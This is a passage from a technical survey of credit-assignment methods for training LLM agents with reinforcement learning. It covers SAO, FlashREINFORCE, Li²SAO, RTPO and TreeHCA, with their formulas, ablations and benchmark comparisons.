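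Very long tasks gave Zhipu another reason to switch. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the team had to divide GLM-5.2's long attempts into pieces and couldn't easily average them. SemiAnalysis lists SAO "with compaction" among the model's techniques, which probably means the agent condenses its older context when its context window fills up. One attempt might then yield three pieces and another seven. Averaging over pieces is possible, as Kevin's pooled baseline shows, but a critic can score each piece from its own context.

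### An advantage that skips the environment's text

GAE needs a definition of one step. If the software treats every token in the transcript as a step, a 2,000-token test report adds 2,000 steps in which the model did nothing. Let $a_t$ be the last token of a response, $m$ the length of the environment's reply and $v_1,\dots,v_m$ the critic's predictions before each token of that reply. The advantage of $a_t$ is then

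$$\hat A_t=\big(r_t+\gamma v_1-V(h_t)\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\gamma\lambda)^j\,(\gamma v_{j+1}-v_j)+(\gamma\lambda)^{m+1}\hat A_{t+1},$$

with $v_{m+1}=V(h_{t+1})$, the prediction before the model's next token. At $\gamma=\lambda=1$, the predictions inside the reply cancel. At smaller values they don't, and every token of the reply also weakens the credit from later turns. With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.999$, the last factor is only 0.14 after a 2,000-token report.

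SAO counts only the model's own tokens as steps. The reply becomes part of the move from one of these tokens to the next:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}.$$

The formula looks like ordinary GAE, but when $a_t$ ends a response, $h_{t+1}$ includes the whole reply. Later credit is then multiplied by 0.999, however long the reply is.

Hou and colleagues write that this filters out the randomness of the environment's feedback. It removes the critic's predictions inside the feedback, but as Bai and colleagues point out, the feedback itself is still random. If a flaky test fails and the critic's prediction drops from 0.7 to 0.4, the program's last token still gets −0.3.

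SAO also adapts $\lambda$ to the number of tokens $L$ in the episode, using $\lambda=1-1/(1.5L)$. This gives 0.9993 for 1,000 tokens and 0.999993 for 100,000. In both cases $\lambda^L$ is about 0.51, so a surprise at the end of an episode reaches the first token at roughly half strength.

### Training the critic

When the policy changes, its chances of success change too, and the critic has to keep up. SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update, with a learning rate five times as high. Hou and colleagues measured the fit as explained variance,

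$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic no better than a constant. After about 400 steps, it was clearly higher with two updates than with one.

The critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and most of the instability came from the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. SAO freezes these layers and trains the expert layers. Hou and colleagues suspect that the original model's attention already finds the relevant tokens.

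They also pretrained the critic on a much larger set of data before reinforcement learning began. They call an untrained critic a major bottleneck but don't report scores for different amounts of pretraining. Their other tests changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
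| VAPO, an earlier critic-based method, without the mask | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of the task's last eight rewards in place of the critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Freezing attention gained 6.7 points on AIME 2025 and 0.3 on BeyondAIME, while the second critic update helped more on BeyondAIME. Some of this difference may be noise, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The last row shows more clearly that training on single episodes with a running average as the baseline barely changed the model's scores, which were 80.4% and 53.3% before reinforcement learning.

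### Separating the gain from masking

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics with a Python tool and, separately, on software engineering. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and the agent had up to 300 turns for each. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
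|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | – |
| GRPO with the mask | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

Averaged over the four mathematics benchmarks, the mask adds 11.9 points to GRPO, and SAO adds another 4.0. Standard GRPO collapsed near step 160, and its scores come from just before that, so much of the mask's benefit may be that it allowed training to continue. SAO and masked GRPO performed about equally for about 400 steps before their scores diverged.

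SAO's 4.0-point gain combines the effects of single episodes and better critic training. The paper also reports an average of 80.9% for a version of SAO labelled "w/ DIS only" (DIS is its name for the mask), but doesn't define this version. If it means single episodes with the mask and an ordinary critic, single episodes account for a little over 1 point of the gain and the critic improvements for 2.7.

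There is no GRPO run without the mask on SWE-bench Verified, so the mask's contribution to the 4-point gain from 23.0% to 27.0% can't be separated from the rest of what the model learned from reinforcement learning. SAO gains a further 2.8 points, or 14 problems.

VAPO uses a critic, but it still collapsed at around step 90 without the mask. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, however, GRPO trained for 500 steps without collapsing, using ordinary clipping and data up to 16 updates old. Their 4-billion-parameter model was not a mixture of experts, which avoids one source of disagreement between the generation and training software.

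Single episodes are also the only option when each request gets one response, as with a deployed assistant. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the rewarded style changed twice during training, from cute to melodramatic to classical. SAO adapted faster than training that used the average of the last 128 rewards as the baseline. After each change, that average still reflected the old preference.

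### Why token values beat turn values here

Hou and colleagues also tested giving every token in a turn the same advantage. After 400 steps, the scores were:

| Value used for the advantage | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the turn's tokens | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| Prediction at the turn's last token | 87.3 | 62.8 |
| Separate value for each token | 89.8 | 66.8 |

The SAO paper concludes that token-level values give a finer training signal than turn-level values. Li, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite with Turn-PPO. An important difference is that Turn-PPO's critic predicts before the response begins, while the critic in both of SAO's turn-level versions predicts after seeing some or all of the response.

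Take attempt A from the debugging example, and suppose the critic can judge each program as soon as it is complete. With $\lambda=0$, the two designs give:

| Turn | Prediction before the response | Credit | Prediction at its last token | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | +0.6 | 1 | 0 |

In the second design, each program gets the credit that belongs to the next one, and the repair that fixed the bug gets nothing. A real critic would be less certain before the test report, and a larger $\lambda$ would spread the credit out, but the baseline would still depend on the response it scores. The proof that baselines don't bias the policy gradient assumes no such dependence. SAO's experiment is therefore weak evidence against Turn-PPO's design.

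Turn-PPO's own comparison had a weakness in its token-level version, which had to keep $\lambda$ at 1. SAO's length-dependent $\lambda$ avoids that restriction. The tasks also differ, since a long mathematical argument can go wrong in the middle of a turn, while a turn in a web shop is often a single click. Chen, Yang and colleagues showed with VETTA that turn-level and token-level credit can also be combined.

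### One episode without a critic (FlashREINFORCE)

A critic for a large model is expensive. In November 2026, Hu, Zhang and colleagues showed with FlashREINFORCE that single episodes can work without one. The baseline is the average reward of the whole batch, which mixes different tasks:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}R_j,\qquad J(\theta)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{m_iA_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}.$$

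$B$ is the number of episodes, $T_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in episode $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the episode passes a test for drift and 0 otherwise.

This baseline ignores how hard each task is. If the batch average is 0.5, a success on a task that the model solves 90% of the time gets an advantage of +0.5, whereas a baseline of 0.9, the task's own success rate, would give +0.1. The average squared advantage on that task is 0.25 instead of 0.09, so the updates are noisier. But GRPO's groups waste episodes on such a task, because four attempts all succeed 66% of the time and then provide no learning signal.

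Hu and colleagues compared one attempt at each of 128 tasks with four attempts at each of 32, using the same loss for both. Over 30 evaluations on AIME 2024 and 2025, the single-attempt run, which used the batch average, scored 0.43 points higher. Over the last seven, the four-attempt run, which used the group average, scored 0.22 points higher. Scores typically changed by about 0.8 points between evaluations, so there was no clear difference.

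The drift test compares each token's probability at generation, $p$, with its current probability, $q$:

$$d=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

FlashREINFORCE drops an episode from training if its average $d$ exceeds a threshold, set between 0.001 and 0.01 in these experiments. A token whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15 has a $d$ of 0.011. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a $d$ of only 0.0007, although its ratio is 10 and SAO would mask it. FlashREINFORCE doesn't clip or mask individual tokens, so a rare token with a very large ratio can still enter the update if the rest of the episode has barely changed.

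Hu and colleagues test whole episodes because a masked token remains in the context of every later token. When they applied the same measure and threshold to single tokens, training collapsed by step 1,237. The whole-episode version was still stable at step 2,160. SAO also masks single tokens, and its runs of around 1,000 steps are too short to rule out a similar late collapse, though it uses a different model and masking rule.

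Dividing by $T_i$ gives every episode the same weight. Suppose a batch contains a successful episode of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of +0.5 and a failed one of 3,000 tokens with an advantage of −0.5. The two advantages cancel, but if every token had the same weight, the total would be (500 − 1,500)/4,000 = −0.25, and the failed episode would outweigh the successful one. In a test of this change, responses grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens in about 150 updates, and 45% hit the length limit.

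Kevin and AsyncWebRL recommend dividing by a constant instead. The baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Attempts at the same task often have similar lengths, so their positive and negative weights nearly cancel within a group even without dividing by length, whereas the weights in a batch of different tasks don't balance this way.

On mathematics with a Python tool, FlashREINFORCE did better than GRPO with the same number of episodes. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks and the number of tool calls per episode:

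| Model | GRPO | Calls | FlashREINFORCE | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, step 600 | 30.3 | 0 | 37.0 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, step 800 | 60.3 | 1.19 | 67.1 | 1.94 |

The larger model trained on data about eight updates old with FlashREINFORCE and one update old with GRPO. These comparisons change the loss as well as the baseline, so they don't show that single episodes caused the gain.

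Every turn still gets the score of the whole episode, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could assign credit between turns more precisely. Their 7-billion-parameter agent still completed 98.3% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar settings and 96.5% in new ones. GiGPO reached 90.8% and VETTA 95.5% with models of the same size, though in different training setups. Assigning credit precisely to each turn may therefore not be essential on ALFWorld.

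An optional filter is meant to avoid penalizing the correct parts of failed episodes. It ranks the tokens in those episodes by how uncertain the model was when it wrote them and leaves the most predictable ones out of training, because annotated mistakes tended to occur at uncertain points. Leaving out 10% of the tokens raised the 7B model's best tool-use score from 37.0% to 39.4%. Leaving out 80% lowered it to 32.2%, and the model almost stopped calling the tool. Strong filtering removes most of the negative updates, and when Hu and colleagues trained on successes alone, accuracy was only 9.8% and the model made no tool calls.

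### Groups first, single episodes later (Li²SAO)

LiSAO reports that when SAO's critic started untrained, its explained variance after 10 training steps was about −3 on single-turn problems and −5 with Python, far worse than predicting a constant. Explained variance took roughly 30 steps to reach zero. Until then, the policy was learning from these poor predictions.

Li²SAO, from October 2026, uses groups until the critic is ready:

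1. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and the policy learns from GRPO's advantages.
2. The critic learns to predict each attempt's return minus the group's average, so it can't improve just by recognising easy tasks.
3. A further loss pushes the critic's final prediction for a successful attempt at least 0.1 above that for a failed one.
4. Training switches permanently to single episodes and GAE once the critic explains more than 20% of the variation within groups and ranks more than 65% of pairs correctly. These are running averages, and both must hold for ten steps in a row. The switch can't come before step 60 and happens by step 150 at the latest.

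For attempts A to D in the debugging example, the critic's targets are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. B and D open with the same program but end differently, so the critic trains on them only from their second programs onwards. It therefore learns nothing from B and D about how promising their shared opening is. Bai and colleagues argue that a target for the shared part would depend on text the model hadn't written yet, but a value is supposed to average over possible continuations.

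The policy switched at step 142 on single-turn problems and at step 137 with Python. The average scores on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 were:

| Method | Single turn, step 100 | Step 500 | With Python, step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

LiSAO starts slowly in both settings and overtakes GRPO only with Python, where there are several turns for a critic to distinguish. Li²SAO scores best throughout, but the critic doesn't affect the policy before the switch, so it can't explain the 7.4-point lead over GRPO at step 100. Li²SAO also uses SAO's mask instead of GRPO's clipping, so that lead must come from the mask or from chance. Part of the final lead may have the same source.

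Li²SAO was also slightly faster than LiSAO, taking 28.9 hours on single-turn problems and 33.1 hours with Python. Responses were still short during the group stage, so waiting for the slowest one added little time.

Bai and colleagues then trained two 30-billion-parameter models on software engineering for 200 steps. The percentages of SWE-bench Verified problems solved were:

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
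|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.6 | 49.2 |
| GRPO | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| GSPO | 25.8 | 53.6 |
| LiSAO | 25.4 | 53.2 |
| Li²SAO | 27.2 | 54.2 |

Li²SAO solved seven more problems out of 500 than GSPO, which also uses groups, on the general model and three more on the coding model. On both models, LiSAO beat GRPO but not GSPO, so with an untrained critic, training on single episodes saved time but did not solve more problems than the best group method.

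## Replaying each turn from the same state (RTPO)

GiGPO can compare actions fairly only where several episodes happen to reach the same state. RTPO (reverse-turn policy optimization), which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, instead returns to saved states and has the model continue from each several times. It does this for every turn, starting with the last.

### One backward sweep

Training on a task goes as follows:

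1. The model completes an ordinary episode, called the trunk. Before each turn, the software saves the state of the environment and the exact text that the model sees.
2. The software restores the state before the last turn. The model writes several new responses from there, called siblings, and the environment scores them.
3. Each sibling's advantage is its return minus the siblings' average return. A PPO-style update then changes the weights.
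4. The software loads the new weights into the generating program and restores the state one turn earlier. The new siblings continue to the end of the episode, but only their tokens from the replayed turn enter the loss.
5. The sweep continues in this way back to the first turn.

The trunk supplies the starting states, and the model doesn't train on the trunk's tokens. All siblings in a comparison share a starting state, which removes the "state already reached" term from the turn's credit. The main experiments use two siblings, so the average estimate is half the true advantage. With only one sibling, the estimate would always be zero.

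B's second program, for example, resubmits the code that passed 0.6 of the tests. This has a 0.6 chance of success, in a state whose value is 0.7. If one sibling resubmits the code and the other writes a typical repair, the resubmission gets −0.5 in 28% of comparisons, +0.5 in 18% and 0 in the other 54%. The average is −0.05, as in the earlier comparison of two attempts from one state. But a single comparison can still be wrong, because each sibling gets only one playout and the result depends partly on chance after that turn.

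The reverse order deals with stale continuations. In the earlier log-file example, an older model repaired the program only 20% of the time after reading the log, so training discouraged reading it. RTPO trains the repair turn first. Suppose this raises the success rate after reading the log to 50% and leaves the rate after guessing at 36%. When RTPO then trains the first turn, the improved model continues from each sibling, so reading the log leads to success more often than guessing.

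This works only if the agent read the log in the trunk. If it guessed instead, the sweep trains it to make repairs without the log, and reading the log in the first turn still looks like a bad choice. A trunk with a fatal early mistake is also a poor starting point, because all later siblings fail and their advantages are zero. Li and colleagues suggest generating several trunks and replaying a successful one.

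### The text the model saw

RTPO's remaining change concerns the importance ratio. Agents often drop older text to save space. The chat format of Qwen3, the model in these experiments, removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the prompt. If the training software then evaluates the whole transcript, with that reasoning included, it computes

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid\text{full transcript})}{\mu(a_t\mid c_k)}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid c_k)}{\mu(a_t\mid c_k)},$$

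where $c_k$ is the text that the model actually saw, including what it has written so far in this turn. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 given the shortened text and the same weights give it 0.05 given the full transcript. The ratio is 0.5 before any update has taken place, and PPO treats this as drift.

With GRPO, the average per-token ratio between training and generation started at 0.89 on mathematics tasks and rose to 0.97 after 30 steps. On search tasks it rose only from about 0.80 to 0.83 in 14 steps. If every token had a ratio of 0.83, the product over 100 tokens would be about one in 120 million. RTPO stores $c_k$ and trains on it, which kept the ratio at 1.0. Storing $c_k$ doesn't require replay or a reverse order. Kevin gets the same benefit by making each turn a separate training sample with its own context.

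### Benchmark results

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a Python tool, for up to three turns, and on web search, for up to six. They compared RTPO with GRPO and with SeeUPO, which also updates the last turn first but trains on the full transcript and reuses old continuations. The table shows three of the eight benchmarks and the average of all eight:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | HotpotQA | Average of eight |
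|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.3 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 37.0 |
| GRPO | 10.0 | 82.3 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| SeeUPO | 20.0 | 84.2 | 54.3 | 57.7 |
| RTPO | 33.3 | 86.2 | 64.9 | 61.7 |

The paper's headline gains for RTPO are 21.50% over the episode-level method, GRPO, and 10.76% over the turn-level method, SeeUPO. These figures come from subtracting each method's percentage improvement over the untrained model from RTPO's. The improvements in average score are 66.78% for RTPO, 45.28% for GRPO and 56.02% for SeeUPO. RTPO's average score is 7.95 points higher than GRPO's and 3.98 points higher than SeeUPO's. HotpotQA and four extra problems solved on AIME 2024 together account for three quarters of the lead over SeeUPO.

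In another experiment, all methods had the full history during generation. This removed the mismatch, so differences in their scores mainly reflect credit assignment. With a 4-billion-parameter model, RTPO averaged 79.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, only about one point above ARPO (78.2%), which branches where the model is uncertain. SeeUPO averaged 76.3%, and Tree-GRPO, which branches at random, averaged 74.7%. On AIME 2024, RTPO scored lower than ARPO and SeeUPO.

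The choice of context seems to matter more than the credit rule. RTPO's 4B model solved 66.7% of AIME 2024 problems with the full history, twice the share solved by the 8B model whose earlier reasoning had been removed.

To test the fresh continuations, Li and colleagues compared RTPO with a version that reused continuations from the start of the sweep and corrected them with a capped importance ratio. They counted an answer as a hit if the output contained the correct answer anywhere:

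| Benchmark | Questions | Hits, reused continuations | Hits, fresh continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 103 | 24 | 30 |
| XBench | 100 | 8 | 15 |
| WebWalkerQA | 200 | 12 | 19 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,096 | 261 | 254 |

With fresh continuations, the agent answered six or seven more questions correctly on each of the three benchmarks that need long searches. This fits the theory, but the gains are small.

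### What replay costs

Suppose every episode has $K$ turns and the software replays each turn with $m$ siblings. A sibling that starts in turn $k$ has to play $K-k+1$ turns, so one sweep generates

$$K+m\,\frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

turns and trains on $mK$ of them. With two siblings and three turns, the model generates 15 turns and trains on 6. With 50 turns, it generates 2,600 and trains on 100. The sweep also needs a restored environment for every sibling and a transfer of new weights after every turn. According to Zhang, resetting an agent's environment can take from seconds to minutes.

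Li and colleagues measured how much compute RTPO uses on τ³-Airline, where an agent queries and changes an airline's database. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks and tested it on 20 others, with four attempts at each. RTPO used 21.5 GPU-hours, 41% more than GRPO's 15.2. RTPO succeeded in 14 of 80 attempts (17.5%), Tree-GRPO in 13 (16.25%) and GRPO in 9 (11.25%).

When RTPO trained for about as long as GRPO, both succeeded in 11.25% of attempts. RTPO solved 7 of the 20 tasks at least once in four attempts, and GRPO solved 5. The benchmark is a weak test of tool use, because Tree-GRPO succeeded in 13 of its 80 attempts without a working tool call. It made only one call, which failed.

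With two siblings per state, 89.6% of the advantages were zero, so most siblings provided no learning signal. Two pass-or-fail results differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success, so at least half of such comparisons are expected to tie even at the best value, $p = 1/2$. Adding a third sibling reduced the share of zeros to 82.7% and raised the success rate to 20%, but used 31% more GPU-hours.

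### Frozen turns in a shared network

Li and colleagues prove by backward induction that the reverse order leads to the best possible policy under certain assumptions. In the last turn, each response has a fixed expected reward, so with enough samples the model can learn which response is best. Once the last turn's policy is fixed, each response in the turn before it also has a fixed expected return, so the model can learn the best response there too. The same argument applies to each earlier turn, back to the first.

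The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and response, and it assumes that later policies stay frozen while earlier turns train. But a language model uses the same weights for all turns. RTPO freezes a later turn only by leaving its tokens out of the loss, so an update to an earlier turn can still change what the model does later.

As an extreme case, suppose the model had a single adjustable probability of reading the log, which applied in both turns of the log-file task. Training the second turn pushes this probability towards 0, because that turn should repair the program. Training the first turn then pushes it towards 1, because that turn should read the log. The agent ends up reading the log twice and never repairing the program. A real model's probabilities can vary with the context of each turn, so the interference should be much weaker, but the theorem does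 not limit it.

The paper extends the theorem to neural networks by assuming that, for each turn, some setting of the weights produces the best policy. The theorem still doesn't fully apply to the actual agent, because each turn could need different weights while the agent needs one setting that works for all turns. The extension also still assumes that the policy at later turns is frozen. Li and colleagues describe the table version as an idealised case and don't claim that it guarantees convergence for the actual model. They also don't report how much the policy at later turns changes while earlier turns train, which could be measured by comparing the probabilities of stored later-turn responses before and after each update.

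The claim about fresh continuations doesn't depend on freezing. Siblings always come from the weights at the start of the stage, so their returns correctly reflect how that model behaves in later turns, even if that behaviour has just changed.

### When replay measures the effect of an action

Restoring a state allows a fair comparison only if the restoration is complete. In the survey's formal part, Zhang defines the effect of an action $a$, relative to an alternative $a'$, as

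$$\Delta=\mathbb E\big[R(a)-R(a')\mid\text{same state before the action}\big].$$

The average difference between replayed branches is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if both branches start from the same effective state and then use the same later policy, scoring rule and sources of randomness. The effective state is everything that can influence what follows, such as files, running processes and data on a server, whether or not it appears in the transcript.

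A turn's effect is defined relative to the policy that takes the later turns. In the log-file example, reading the log instead of guessing has an effect of 0.20 − 0.36 = −0.16 when the older model takes those turns and 0.90 − 0.36 = +0.54 when the newer one does. Both values are correct for their respective policies.

A simulator's database is easy to restore, but a live website may have changed by the time the second branch visits it. Zhang recommends repeating the same action from the same restored state to measure how much the results vary even when the action doesn't change. Feeding the same text back into the model can also introduce small differences, because doing so may not reproduce the model's original internal state.

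Without restoration, the record of an episode may be unable to show even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a hidden variable $Z$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The recorded text is always the same, the action always equals $Z$, and the reward is always 1. To make this concrete, suppose a server is either healthy ($Z=0$) or stuck ($Z=1$), and an operator restarts it exactly when a status light shows that it is stuck. The transcript doesn't mention the light. Two different worlds would produce the same records:

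| Server | Operator's action | Recorded reward | World 1: reward with restart / without | World 2: reward with restart / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | No restart | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Stuck | Restart | 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

In world 1, a restart is harmless and a stuck server fails without one. Restarting always succeeds and not restarting succeeds half the time, so the effect of a restart is 1 − ½ = +½. In world 2, a restart ruins the task on a healthy server, and a stuck server would have worked without one. Restarting succeeds half the time and not restarting always succeeds, so the effect is ½ − 1 = −½. Both worlds produce identical records, so collecting more can't show which one is real. Restoring a healthy server and restarting it would distinguish them, because the task succeeds in world 1 and fails in world 2.

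The problem in the example arises only if the action depends on something missing from the record. If a model chooses its action by sampling from the recorded text alone, the choice is random given that text, so hidden facts about the server can't influence it. The problem returns when a method compares turns using less information than the model had, as GiGPO does when it groups turns by the current page alone.

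### How often papers repeat their training runs

Small differences between methods are hard to interpret without repeated training runs. Zhang collected 69 papers on credit assignment and checked the full text of 42. Only 9 of the 27 papers on agentic, mixed or multi-agent settings and 1 of the 15 on reasoning reported repeated training runs. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

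Zhang also cut the survey's earlier compilation of reported gains, because the papers differed too much in models, data and compute budgets to be ranked. The RTPO paper gives spreads for its main results, but they appear to cover three evaluations of each trained model. RTPO's spread on AIME 2024 is zero, which is little evidence of what a second training run would produce.

### Looking back from the outcome (HCAPO)

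Hindsight credit assignment, introduced by Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2019, needs no replay. It asks how much more common an action is among successful episodes than among all episodes from the same state. Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the action's value:

$$\frac{P(l\mid S,\text{success})}{\pi(l\mid S)}=\frac{Q(S,l)}{V(S)}.$$

Suppose the model opens with B and D's shared program in half its attempts. That program leads to success 70% of the time, compared with 50% overall. It therefore makes up 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 70% of successful attempts. The ratio is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and multiplying it by the overall success rate gives the program's value of 0.7.

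Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so an agent can't count these frequencies. HCAPO (2026) uses the model itself to estimate them. According to *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026), HCAPO shows the model a successful outcome and measures how probable each recorded action then becomes. It adjusts these scores for length, divides them by the episode's average and limits extreme values before combining them with the usual returns. Zhang instead describes HCAPO as generating alternative continuations for each turn.

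Either way, the method doesn't rerun the environment, but its credit is only as accurate as the model's judgement. Bayes' rule holds for the true frequencies, which the model's estimates may not match. A model given the answer may rate a lucky guess as sensible, and Zhang notes that knowing the outcome doesn't separate luck from contribution.

### Branching after a harmful turn (TreeHCA)

TreeHCA, from October 2026, uses hindsight to decide where new episodes would be most informative. Like IGPO, it measures how much each turn changes the model's average log-probability of the correct answer. If a search turn lowers this log-probability by more than 0.14, TreeHCA returns to the history before that turn. The model writes two alternative turns, and the environment runs both. TreeHCA picks one at random, with a higher chance for the one that makes the correct answer more likely, and continues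 only that one to the end. The original episode stays in the data.

This selection favours promising alternatives, so their results would overstate how well the policy normally does. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore weight each result in inverse proportion to its score. Suppose two alternatives are equally likely under the policy and have scores of 1 and 3. They are selected 25% and 75% of the time, in proportion to their scores. Weights of 2 and 2/3 make them count equally, since 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × 2/3 both equal 0.5.

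The actual tree doesn't follow this sampling rule, because it also keeps the original turn, which TreeHCA chose to revisit for its low score. Suppose the original turn has a score of 1 and fails, with an advantage of −1, and the alternative has a score of 3 and succeeds, with an advantage of +1. The normalised weights are 0.75 for the original and 0.25 for the alternative, so the turn before the branch gets an advantage of −0.5, whereas equal weights would give it 0. Mukherjee and colleagues prove the correction for the idealised sampling rule and rely on experiments for the tree.

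TreeHCA and RTPO also reduce different errors in a turn's credit. TreeHCA averages over several continuations where it has branched, which reduces the effect of chance in later turns. But it measures every result against the average for the whole task, so the "state already reached" term remains. RTPO removes that term but not the effect of chance in later turns.

On seven question-answering benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter model, TreeHCA answered 44.9% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for HCAPO, 43.6% for IGPO and 43.3% for GiGPO. This comparison used a variant that uses less compute and branches while an episode is still running. According to its pseudocode, the variant keeps only the selected alternative, so each episode remains a single chain and every turn is credited with the final result. The 0.6-point lead over HCAPO may therefore come more from better exploration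 than from better credit assignment.

The full tree version, TreeHCA, did better than AT²PO, a tree method that branches where the model is uncertain. On questions that need several facts, TreeHCA scored 48.5% to AT²PO's 47.6% with a 4B model, and 50.3% to 48.4% with an 8B model. Its training took 9% to 11% longer. TreeHCA's scores are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.75 and 1.27 points.

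A further test on HotpotQA changed the branching rule and the credit rule separately:

| Where to branch | Credit rule | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| After harmful turns | TreeHCA | 51.8% |
| Where the model is uncertain | TreeHCA | 51.2% |
| Where the model is uncertain | AT²PO | 50.8% |
| After harmful turns | AT²PO | 49.6% |
| At random | TreeHCA | 49.0% |
| No branches | GSPO | 47.5% |

Each row reports a single training run, and TreeHCA's HotpotQA scores with this model had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. Every branching method beat the run without branches, but the differences among the top four rows are too small to rank them.
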